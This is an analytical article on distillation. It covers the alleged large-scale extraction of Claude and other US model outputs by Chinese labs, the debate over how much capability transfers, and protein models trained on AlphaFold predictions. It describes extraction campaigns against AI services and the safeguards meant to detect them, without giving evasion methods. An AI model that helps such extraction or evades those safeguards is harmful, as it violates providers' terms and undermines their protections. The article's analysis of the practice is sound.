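In a memo sent on 12 February to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American capabilities, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google reported that month that someone had used 100,000 queries to copy from Gemini, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic published a more detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer, to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic said all three had concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps.

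In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude in the spring (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). The totals rose again in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories.

| Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | February report | June letter | September report |
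|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |

These are minimums, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified them. The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so its figures can't be added together.

The US government's position hardened over the year. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models, but wrote that the resulting models don't replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity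 agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

China's commerce ministry replied that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in June. The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

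### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Much of this evidence comes from the people who did the training, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's claims.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. For a 2026 paper, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating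 several AI agents on a programming problem, then trained a smaller model on them.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a developer pays once for the answer to a hard question and can then train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

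The documents show that training on American outputs was a normal and openly described practice in China. They are weaker evidence about the companies' flagship models, because these projects were small and most had narrow aims. Reuters also found that government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but don't tell companies to use American models as teachers.

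Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese models. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### The case for a large gain

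Anthropic argues that distillation lets a competitor acquire powerful capabilities with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them. In February it wrote that the rapid advances of the Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it reported that, in its own research, training on a frontier model's outputs can deliver "significant uplift" in coding, agentic work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. It also argued that the gains can spread beyond the tasks in the training data because reasoning affects performance on nearly every task.

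Anthropic is well placed to run such experiments because it can train student models on Claude's complete outputs and measure what they learn. But it reports the finding without giving the students' scores before and after training or a control's score. In the earlier experiments, those scores often changed the conclusion.

In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the economic case that a company training on OpenAI's and Anthropic's outputs can approximate their results without a comparable investment. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. IAPS acknowledges that people disagree about how serious the threat is, and it recommends sanctions "regardless of their current efficacy". Its argument is therefore precautionary, as is the Frontier Model Forum's warning that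 outsiders may reproduce a model's core capabilities.

IAPS also points out that the companies carried on although they presumably knew they were violating the terms of service, which suggests that they valued the outputs. So does Anthropic's report that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This behaviour is good evidence that the outputs were useful, but not that they were decisive. Collecting answers costs little compared with training a large model, so even a modest improvement would justify the expense.

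SCSP, another American think tank, stresses in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the student model keeps what it has learned even after its developer loses access to the teacher, and that anyone can build on the student if its developer publishes the weights. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, add that copying makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is. They compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Yet they too call the amount of capability that transfers "unclear and disputed".

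### Counting the tokens

Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, replied in Interconnects to Anthropic's February post. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as he assumed, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers ten times that a reasonable dataset. He concluded that the outputs could meaningfully improve post-training, but doubted that they were a crucial factor.

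The same calculation can be applied to DeepSeek and to the later figure for Alibaba:

| | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16.4 million | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

Lambert called DeepSeek's share negligible, though it was not small compared with the 4.3 billion tokens that R1's distilled models learned from. But those models had no earlier training in long reasoning, whereas DeepSeek already had R1 and the means to train its successors, so it had less to gain from a dataset of that size. After Lambert wrote, Anthropic counted 80 times as many DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July as in its whole February report.

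Alibaba's total would exceed the trillion tokens on which Meta pretrained the smaller LLaMA models, but such a total is a poor measure of usable training data. In agentic work, a single task can take dozens of exchanges, and each request usually repeats the conversation so far, so the same text may be counted many times. Developers also discard much of what they collect. Lambert wrote in August that datasets for this kind of fine-tuning have typically contained about a million prompts. The number of tokens per exchange is also a guess. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing and AI progress, puts MiniMax's total at perhaps 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, below the bottom of Lambert's range.

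### Outputs as a seed for reinforcement learning

In his August post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains why he expects even a large dataset to have a limited effect. A developer uses a teacher model's outputs early, to teach its own model the basics of a skill. The developer then has its model generate more solutions, trains it on the good ones, and finishes with a long period of reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks the first step matters most when a company enters a field where its models are far behind, such as research-level physics, which the CritPt benchmark tests.

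The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, needs the student model's own attempts. The teacher model can't supply these, because its solutions contain no information about which of the student's tendencies cause errors. According to Lambert, producing the attempts accounts for most of the computing cost of reinforcement learning. A company that trains on another model's outputs still has to pay that cost.

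Early help can nonetheless make the later stage work much better. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns only from problems that it solves at least once. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the pass@k formula implies that the model learns from 1.6% of the problems. If training on a teacher's examples first raises the success rate to 10%, it learns from 81%. Without the teacher, the model would initially need nearly 1,700 attempts at each problem to reach the same share, about a hundred times as many. This advantage shrinks as the model without a teacher improves and succeeds more often.

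Beren Millidge, a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, argued in June that such a start is convenient but not necessary. He says a developer can instead train the model on its own rare successes and repeat, which works but wastes some computation. He adds that developers usually struggle less with getting early successes than with building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on, and that a teacher's reasoning traces don't help build those tasks.

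Millidge's best evidence is DeepSeek's large base model, which came close to the finished R1 on AIME through reinforcement learning alone. The same approach worked poorly on DeepSeek's smaller models, so his argument is stronger for the very large models at issue in this dispute. It is also hard to find a base model whose training text contains no reasoning from other models. Millidge himself doubts that Microsoft removed all such reasoning from the training text of a recent model, because it is now all over the internet.

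Millidge also compares the practice with that of American companies, which use firms such as Scale and Mercor to hire specialists in mathematics, medicine or finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. He argues that Chinese companies could hire equally good experts at home, but use American models because they are cheaper and less trouble. If he is right, Chinese companies that lost access would spend more money and time, but could still train their models in the same skills.

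If a student model could learn the same skills without a teacher, as Millidge holds, the teacher's contribution is closer to eliciting those skills with less compute than to transferring capability. But a company with few chips may not have enough compute to train them without a teacher, in which case the teacher gives it skills it could not, in practice, get otherwise.

Lambert and the US agencies also disagree about particular models. In August Lambert judged from the release dates that Claude Fable 5 had probably played no part in training Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.AI's GLM-5.2. In September the agencies listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly used to train Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop. Both could be right if Moonshot collected some Fable 5 outputs, but too late or too few to affect Kimi K3.

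Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to next-token training, in which a student model picks up phrases that recur in its teacher's text. These slips suggest that Claude's outputs were in the training data, but they don't measure the models' ability, since the student models trained by Dong and colleagues also picked up a teacher's assigned identity from text that never mentioned it.

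### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), published in April, is the most explicit attempt to put a number on the gain. It asks whether companies with a tenth of their rivals' computing power can keep up by using it more efficiently. The saving from distillation can be written as

$$g = \frac{\text{compute an ordinary model needs to reach a score}}{\text{compute the student needs to reach the same score}}$$

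If $g$ is 4, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute performs as though it had four tenths. Epoch AI guesses that $g$ is "several-fold" across a broad range of abilities and probably below 10. It can be much larger for a company that cares only about one narrow skill.

The estimate combines three kinds of evidence. The first is DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models judging by their GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less judging by MATH. Epoch AI distrusts such a wide spread, so it looked for cases that cover more benchmarks. It cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit because distillation was only one part of Olmo's recipe. It also cites OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have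 several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy and notes that it mixes savings in tokens with savings in parameters, neither of which translates neatly into compute. The comparison for the Qwen models also attributes to the teacher all of the gain from reasoning training, although DeepSeek's control made much of the same gain without a teacher. American companies train their own models to reason too, so the part of the saving that comes from reasoning training does not help close the gap between them and their imitators.

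OpenAI's mini models are also an awkward comparison because OpenAI owns the teacher model and can train on its full probabilities and reasoning, which outsiders usually can't get. Preference votes are also the kind of test that made Alpaca and Vicuna look like ChatGPT's equals in 2023. Epoch AI itself observes that mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall, and that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks.

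Even so, a several-fold saving in compute is plausible and compatible with Lambert's and Millidge's account. A seed that spares a company thousands of failed attempts saves compute, and Lambert himself describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for companies that can't buy enough chips. The two sides differ more in tone than in substance. With a threefold saving, the Chinese laboratories would still do most of the work, but the saving would matter a great deal to a company with a tenth of its rival's chips.

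### Why exchange counts and benchmarks can't settle it

Exchange counts measure how much a company collected, which earlier results show is only loosely related to what a student model learns. Muennighoff and colleagues' student gained almost nothing from 58,000 extra examples, and Guha and colleagues found that the best teacher was not the strongest model. Some of the exchanges had purposes other than imitation. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, and had it write uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions. The grades might improve a model's abilities, while the replies mainly affect which topics it will discuss.

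Benchmarks measure the outcome but not its cause. SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. These values are approximate readings from a chart:

| | Gap in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |

A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5. The US agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024. Most of the narrowing had happened by then or soon after, and the gap widened again during 2025, while the companies were allegedly copying on an industrial scale. This timing doesn't prove that copying achieved little, because Chinese developers may have trained on American outputs earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have widened more in 2025 if they had stopped. SCSP also says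 that convergence doesn't establish causation.

The gap also depends on what American companies do and on how each side treats benchmarks. Lambert believes that Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI's simpler explanation for why the gap has changed little overall is that the gap in computing power hasn't changed much either.

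Training a control student without the American outputs would settle the question. But only the Chinese companies could do this for their own flagship models, and a second full training run would be very expensive.

### What happens when access ends

The closest available test is to see how a company's new models perform after it loses access to the American model it was learning from. In April Kratsios said that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese models should fall steadily further behind, especially in newly developed skills. If the outputs only help to start a model's training, new models should arrive somewhat later or cost more to train, but perform about as well as before.

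The effect may take a while to appear, because companies can keep using answers they have already collected and can learn from each other's open models. Lambert thinks open models may even be easier to learn from than Claude or GPT, which would reduce the loss.

The first evidence came on 26 November in a Reuters report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship is stalled too.

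If the source is right, the delay counts against the view that American outputs hardly matter, because a company that could easily replace them would have been less likely to fall behind schedule. But this is one anonymous statement about one model, and GLM-5.5 is also an ambitious project, designed with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's latest release. Since 19 November, US rules have also restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, which could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely, but this forecast is about chips and doesn't show how valuable Claude's outputs are.

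Z.AI has kept improving its models in the meantime. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. GLM-5.5's scores will show more clearly than its delay whether a shortage of chips or the loss of American models' outputs held it back. A chip shortage should hurt it in every subject, so if it trailed American models mainly in agentic coding, which the alleged campaigns targeted, the missing outputs would be the more likely cause.

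## Protein models trained on AlphaFold's published predictions

For several years, protein researchers have trained new models on the predictions of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that computes the shapes of proteins. This is the best-documented biological case of training on another model's outputs, because the researchers report where the predictions came from and can compare the new models' answers with laboratory measurements. The dispute over Chinese models has no comparable student model to serve as a control.

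### Structure prediction and the AlphaFold database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can easily read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, but measuring the shape of a single protein can take months or years. Researchers deposit the shapes they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 proteins had a measured shape, compared with billions of known sequences. Structure prediction aims to fill this gap by computing a protein's shape from its sequence.

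AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy for most proteins in CASP14, a 2020 contest that tested entrants on newly measured protein shapes they had not seen. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurately the model has placed it relative to its surroundings. Jumper and colleagues checked the scores against 10,795 measured protein chains that were newer than the training data. The correlation with true accuracy was 0.76, and the best-fitting line was

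$$\text{true accuracy} = 0.997 \times \text{pLDDT} - 1.17$$

Protein chains with an AlphaFold 2 confidence score of 90 had a true accuracy of about 89 on average. Developers can use the score to discard doubtful predictions without laboratory experiments. It is a weaker check than the official answer to a mathematics problem because it comes from the same model as the prediction. Filtering by the score doesn't remove mistakes that AlphaFold 2 makes with high confidence.

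In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions in a public database. The review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* notes that the database is open access and that DeepMind also published AlphaFold's code. The student models described here therefore learned from outputs that DeepMind had published for reuse. Nobody had to extract them from a closed service, so these experiments don't test how well such a service could protect a model.

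Published predictions can also go out of date. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human entries (about 3%) conflicted with the current version of UniProt, the collection of protein sequences the database relies on.

### AlphaFold 2's training on its own predictions

The first model trained on AlphaFold 2's predictions was AlphaFold 2 itself. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on PDB structures, and this network was already highly accurate. They used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences and kept a subset with high confidence scores. Then they trained the same kind of network from scratch on a mixture of these predictions and PDB structures, and it was considerably more accurate than the first.

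The training used no stronger teacher model, so the improvement must have come from the procedure. The confidence filter may have left predictions that were better than the first network's average, as checking answers can in mathematics. The second network also had to predict the same shape from less information, because in training it often received only a section of a protein and a sample of the related sequences that AlphaFold 2 uses as evidence.

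A student model that improves after training on AlphaFold's predictions might therefore also have improved after training on its own predictions. Apple's SimpleFold team trained a control student to test this possibility.

### SimpleFold and its controls

AlphaFold 2 has many parts designed specifically for proteins. One of them, for example, keeps the distances among any three amino acids geometrically consistent. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, asked whether a model needs such parts. They used ordinary transformer blocks, the general-purpose components of language models, and trained them with a method called flow matching. It takes the known atom positions $x$ of a protein and a set of random positions $\epsilon$, and mixes them:

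$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the finished structure. The network receives the mixture and the amino acid sequence, and learns to predict $x - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise $\epsilon$ to the structure $x$. To fold a new protein, it starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step in the direction it predicts. Training the network on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 is the protein equivalent of imitation training.

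The largest SimpleFold model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 million predicted structures and 160,000 experimental ones from the PDB. Wang and colleagues kept only predictions with high average confidence. Some of the predictions came from Meta's ESMFold and the rest from AlphaFold.

The main measure of success is the TM-score, which compares the predicted and measured shapes after laying one over the other as closely as possible:

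$$\text{TM-score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2}$$

Here $L$ is the number of amino acids, $d_i$ is how far amino acid $i$ is from its measured position, and $d_0$ is a distance that depends on the protein's length. An amino acid in exactly the right place adds 1 to the sum, one off by $d_0$ adds a half, and one far away adds almost nothing.

| Mean TM-score | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 harder proteins) |
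|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold came close to AlphaFold 2 on CAMEO22 but fell well behind on CASP14, where it slightly outscored ESMFold. Wang and colleagues stress that it achieved over 95% of AlphaFold 2's performance on most CAMEO22 measures. But a smaller SimpleFold trained without any predictions achieved 91% of AlphaFold 2's TM-score there, so the 95% figure overstates how much the predictions helped.

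As a control, Wang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter SimpleFold on PDB structures alone and had it predict shapes for the protein sequences in the AlphaFold and ESMFold data. They filtered these predictions by the model's own confidence scores, trained a new model on those that remained, and repeated the process.

| Mean TM-score | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| PDB only | 0.785 | 0.606 |
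| PDB and its own predictions, after two rounds | 0.805 | 0.649 |
| PDB and the teachers' predictions | 0.829 | 0.680 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| Share of the gap closed, own predictions | 26% | 18% |
| Share of the gap closed, teachers' predictions | 56% | 31% |

Roughly half of the improvement came without a stronger teacher. The teachers' predictions added the rest, or 31% of the original gap on CAMEO22 and 13% on CASP14. More rounds might have helped the control a little, but on CASP14 its first round raised the score by 0.038 and its second by only 0.005. The control also benefited somewhat from the teachers indirectly, because its sequences had already passed the teachers' confidence filters.

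The teachers' contribution looks like capability transfer, but the training data may overlap with the test proteins, which weakens the evidence. Wang and colleagues used PDB structures only up to May 2020, which keeps the measured shapes of the test proteins out of training. The training data could still include AlphaFold 2's predictions for the same proteins or close relatives, and Wang and colleagues don't mention removing them when they describe the data. The student may therefore have memorised some of its teachers' predictions for the test proteins.

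### The amount of training data

Wang and colleagues also trained the 700-million-parameter model on four datasets of increasing size. The first contained the PDB structures. The second added 270,000 predictions from a carefully curated part of UniProt, the third added 1.9 million representing different groups of similar structures, and the fourth expanded those 1.9 million to 8.6 million by taking more members of each group. Accuracy on CAMEO22 tended to rise with the amount of data.

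Scores for models of different sizes suggest that most of the benefit came early. A 100-million-parameter SimpleFold model trained on about 2 million structures scored 0.803 on CAMEO22 and 0.611 on CASP14. The 700-million-parameter model trained on PDB structures alone did worse on both, so the predictions more than made up for a sevenfold difference in size.

| SimpleFold model | Training structures | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
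|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion parameters | about 2 million | 0.835 | 0.712 |
| 3 billion parameters | about 9 million | 0.837 | 0.720 |

The largest model had nearly twice as many parameters and more than four times as much training data as the next largest, but it scored only slightly higher. The extra structures came from groups already represented in the smaller dataset, so they may have added little new information.

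### Differences between the student and its teacher

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and an alignment, a table of related sequences from other organisms. The alignment contains clues about the shape because two positions in the chain that tend to change together over the course of evolution probably touch in the folded protein. SimpleFold receives only the one sequence, so training on AlphaFold 2's predictions can't teach it to use those clues.

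If the alignments explain AlphaFold 2's lead, the lead should disappear for proteins without known relatives. On 77 such proteins, the largest SimpleFold scored 0.433 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.430. On 62 proteins designed by computer, SimpleFold led by 0.852 to 0.831. The designed proteins also make it less likely that memorisation explains all of SimpleFold's success, since a database of natural proteins probably doesn't contain them.

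Future student models may be able to use the same evidence as AlphaFold 2. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an update to the database, which now provides the alignments behind the predictions, according to *The 2026 Nucleic Acids Research database issue*.

The training method may also account for some of SimpleFold's deficit. Other researchers made AlphaFlow by fine-tuning AlphaFold 2 with flow matching. AlphaFlow still uses alignments, but it scored 0.740 on CASP14, 0.105 below AlphaFold 2. SimpleFold scored 0.125 below AlphaFold 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that these tests favour models trained to give a single best answer, because each test protein has only one reference shape. A flow-matching model learns to produce a range of plausible shapes, which is useful for proteins that move but doesn't help on these tests.

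Other differences favour the student, SimpleFold. Its PDB data ran to May 2020, two years later than AlphaFold 2's. It also received features from ESM2, a protein language model trained on about 65 million sequences, according to *Learning Topological Representations of Protein Structure and Dynamics* (2026). SimpleFold therefore had a lot of information about proteins from sources other than the PDB and AlphaFold 2. ESM2 may explain why the version trained on PDB structures alone was already so good. It doesn't explain why the teachers' predictions helped more than the model's own, because all versions, including the controls, used it.

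SimpleFold and ESMFold also share some failures. On a few test proteins, both folded the local pieces correctly but arranged them wrongly relative to each other. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ESM2, which both models use. SimpleFold could also have learned the errors from ESMFold's predictions. Comparing its failures with those of the self-trained control would help distinguish between these explanations.

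### Removing the predictions partway through training

ByteDance's *SeedFold* (2025) describes a more direct test. The company expanded its training set to 26.5 million structures, 147 times the number of experimental ones. About 3.3 million came from the AlphaFold database, and ByteDance generated another 23 million by running AlphaFold 2's published weights on sequences from environmental microbes.

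ByteDance wanted so many predictions because newer protein models have to learn more of the rules of geometry from examples. AlphaFold 2's network has some of these rules built in, for instance that turning a protein around doesn't change its shape. Newer models, including AlphaFold 3, rely more on a general-purpose transformer that lacks them. AlphaFold 2's predictions follow the rules, so newer models can learn them by training on the predictions.

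For the test, ByteDance took a partly trained SeedFold and continued training one copy with the predicted structures and another without them. Without them, accuracy on single protein chains fell immediately and significantly. Accuracy at the interfaces between molecules changed less, at least in the short term. This is consistent with the training data, since the predictions covered only single chains and SeedFold could therefore learn about interfaces only from experimental structures.

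The test shows that SeedFold still depended on the predictions late in training, but not that they had to come from AlphaFold 2. Half of its training samples had been predictions. Once these were removed, the model trained on the much smaller set of experimental structures twice as often, which may have led it to overfit them. A third version that continued training with SeedFold's own predictions would have shown whether it needed AlphaFold 2's.

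The finished SeedFold scored slightly higher than AlphaFold 3 on a measure of local accuracy for single proteins (0.889 to 0.88) and successfully predicted 74.0% of protein-protein interfaces, compared with 72.9%. AlphaFold 3 did better on interfaces between proteins and DNA. These results show that a model trained largely on AlphaFold 2's predictions can compete with AlphaFold 2's successor. They don't measure how much of the gap to its teacher SeedFold closed, because *SeedFold* compares its models with AlphaFold 3 and not with AlphaFold 2, and because SeedFold's network is larger than usual.

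### Learning AlphaFold's quirks

Training on AlphaFold's predictions can also make a model worse. In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied inverse folding, in which a model receives a shape and must find an amino acid sequence that will fold into it. They collected 19,392 proteins that had both an experimental structure and an AlphaFold 2 prediction with an average confidence above 70. The two structures of each protein differed by only about 0.2 ångströms on average, a fraction of an atom's width.

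Tan and colleagues trained each of five inverse-folding models twice, once on the experimental versions of the structures and once on the predicted ones. They measured sequence recovery, the percentage of positions where a model's amino acid matches the natural protein's. They also trained the models on predictions they had repaired, as described below.

| Sequence recovery | Trained and tested on experimental | Trained on predicted, tested on experimental | Trained on repaired, tested on experimental | Trained and tested on predicted |
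|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructGNN | 32.6% | 26.0% | 30.0% | 37.8% |
| GraphTrans | 32.8% | 27.1% | 30.6% | 43.5% |
| GVP | 34.8% | 24.4% | 31.2% | 45.2% |
| ProteinMPNN | 42.3% | 26.5% | 35.2% | 30.5% |
| PiFold | 43.7% | 17.7% | 35.4% | 62.9% |

All five models did worse on experimental structures after training on predictions, and PiFold went from best to worst. But PiFold recovered 62.9% of the amino acids on predicted structures, far more than any of the models recovered on experimental ones, so it had learned something that works only on AlphaFold's output. The predicted structures came from a slightly different set of test proteins.

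Tan and colleagues found that the angles along a protein's backbone cluster more tightly, and bond lengths vary less, in AlphaFold 2's predicted structures than in experimental ones. For one type of bond, the variance in experimental structures was nearly four times as large. Some of the extra variation is physical and some may be measurement error.

AlphaFold 2 computes every position from the amino acid sequence, so small regularities in the positions can reveal which amino acids it was given. This is probably why PiFold did so well on predictions, since tidiness alone doesn't explain it. As an invented example, suppose AlphaFold 2 always made a certain bond 1.530 ångströms long next to one amino acid and 1.532 next to another. An inverse-folding model could work out the sequence from these lengths without learning which amino acids suit the shape. In experimental structures, random variation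 would swamp a difference of 0.002 ångströms, so this method wouldn't work. Real regularities could be just as small and spread over many bonds and angles.

In that case, the student has learned AlphaFold's style without its skill, much as the chat models of 2023 copied ChatGPT's style. Filtering by confidence doesn't prevent this, because the confidence score estimates how close a prediction is to the true shape, and a slightly idealised prediction can be very close. ProteinMPNN doesn't fit the pattern, since the version trained on predictions did worse than the version trained on experimental structures even when tested on predictions. Training on predictions may have failed there for another reason.

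To repair the predictions, Tan and colleagues trained a separate network on experimental structures. They displaced some of the atoms and had the network restore them, so that it learned real local geometry. Passing AlphaFold's predictions through this network hardly changed their overall shapes, but models trained on the repaired versions regained between 55% and 68% of the accuracy they had lost on experimental structures. PiFold's score on predicted structures fell from 62.9% to 46.4%, as one would expect if the repair had erased most of the telltale regularities. The method doesn't replace laboratory data, because the repair network needed experimental structures for training.

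Quirks in AlphaFold's predictions, such as slightly idealised bond lengths, do little harm when a model learns to predict structures from them. A model that copies these bond lengths still puts nearly every atom in the right place, and errors of 0.2 ångströms barely change the TM-score. The quirks matter more in inverse folding, where the model is given the predicted structure and must recover the sequence, because they reveal the sequence during training.

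### Adding predictions to experimental data

An earlier experiment on inverse folding had the opposite result. Hsu, Verkuil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures*, used AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for 12 million sequences and added these to about 16,000 experimental ones. They tested their models on experimental structures.

| Sequence recovery | Experimental only | With 12 million predictions |
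|---|---|---|
| GVP network, 1 million parameters | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Larger GVP network, 21 million | 39.2% | 50.8% |
| GVP network with a transformer, 142 million | 38.3% | 51.6% |

Guessing each amino acid by its natural frequency recovers 9.5% of them. Adding the predictions raised the largest model's score by 13.3 points, but part of that gain came from reducing overfitting. Without the predictions, the larger networks overfitted the 16,000 training structures and did worse than the small one. It is fairer to compare the best model trained with predictions to the best trained without them, a gain of 9.4 points.

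Memorisation is unlikely to explain this gain, because Hsu and colleagues kept whole types of fold out of the training set, which is the stricter kind of held-out test. They also excluded those folds from the sequences they gave AlphaFold 2 and from the alignments it used, so that its predictions couldn't leak information about the test.

The two studies differ in what the predictions added. Tan and colleagues replaced experimental structures with predictions for the same proteins, so the students got less realistic shapes and no new proteins. Hsu and colleagues kept the experimental structures and added predicted ones for millions of sequences that had none. Their training also reduced the harm from AlphaFold's quirks. They hid the least certain quarter of the predicted coordinates, gave the model the confidence scores, and marked each structure as experimental or predicted, so the model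 could learn to treat the two differently. Adding slight random noise to the predicted positions helped a little more, perhaps because it blurred the regularities that reveal the sequence.

Model size mattered too. The small GVP network got worse as Hsu and colleagues added more predictions, and Tan and colleagues' similar GVP network also did worse after training on predictions. But the performance of PiFold, the strongest model on experimental structures in Tan and colleagues' experiment, fell the most. A more capable model seems to benefit more from a good mixture but also to learn shortcuts more readily from a bad one.

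Hsu and colleagues trained their student to produce natural protein sequences from shapes predicted by AlphaFold 2. The sequences came from biology, so the student's gain isn't simply a copy of AlphaFold 2's ability. Hsu and colleagues compare this to a machine translation method in which a model translates real sentences in the target language back into the source language, and the student trains on the pairs. The method works even when the back-translations are poor, because the answers the student learns are real. The 12 million natural sequences may therefore have contributed much of the gain. A control with shapes from a weaker prediction model would show how much depended on AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

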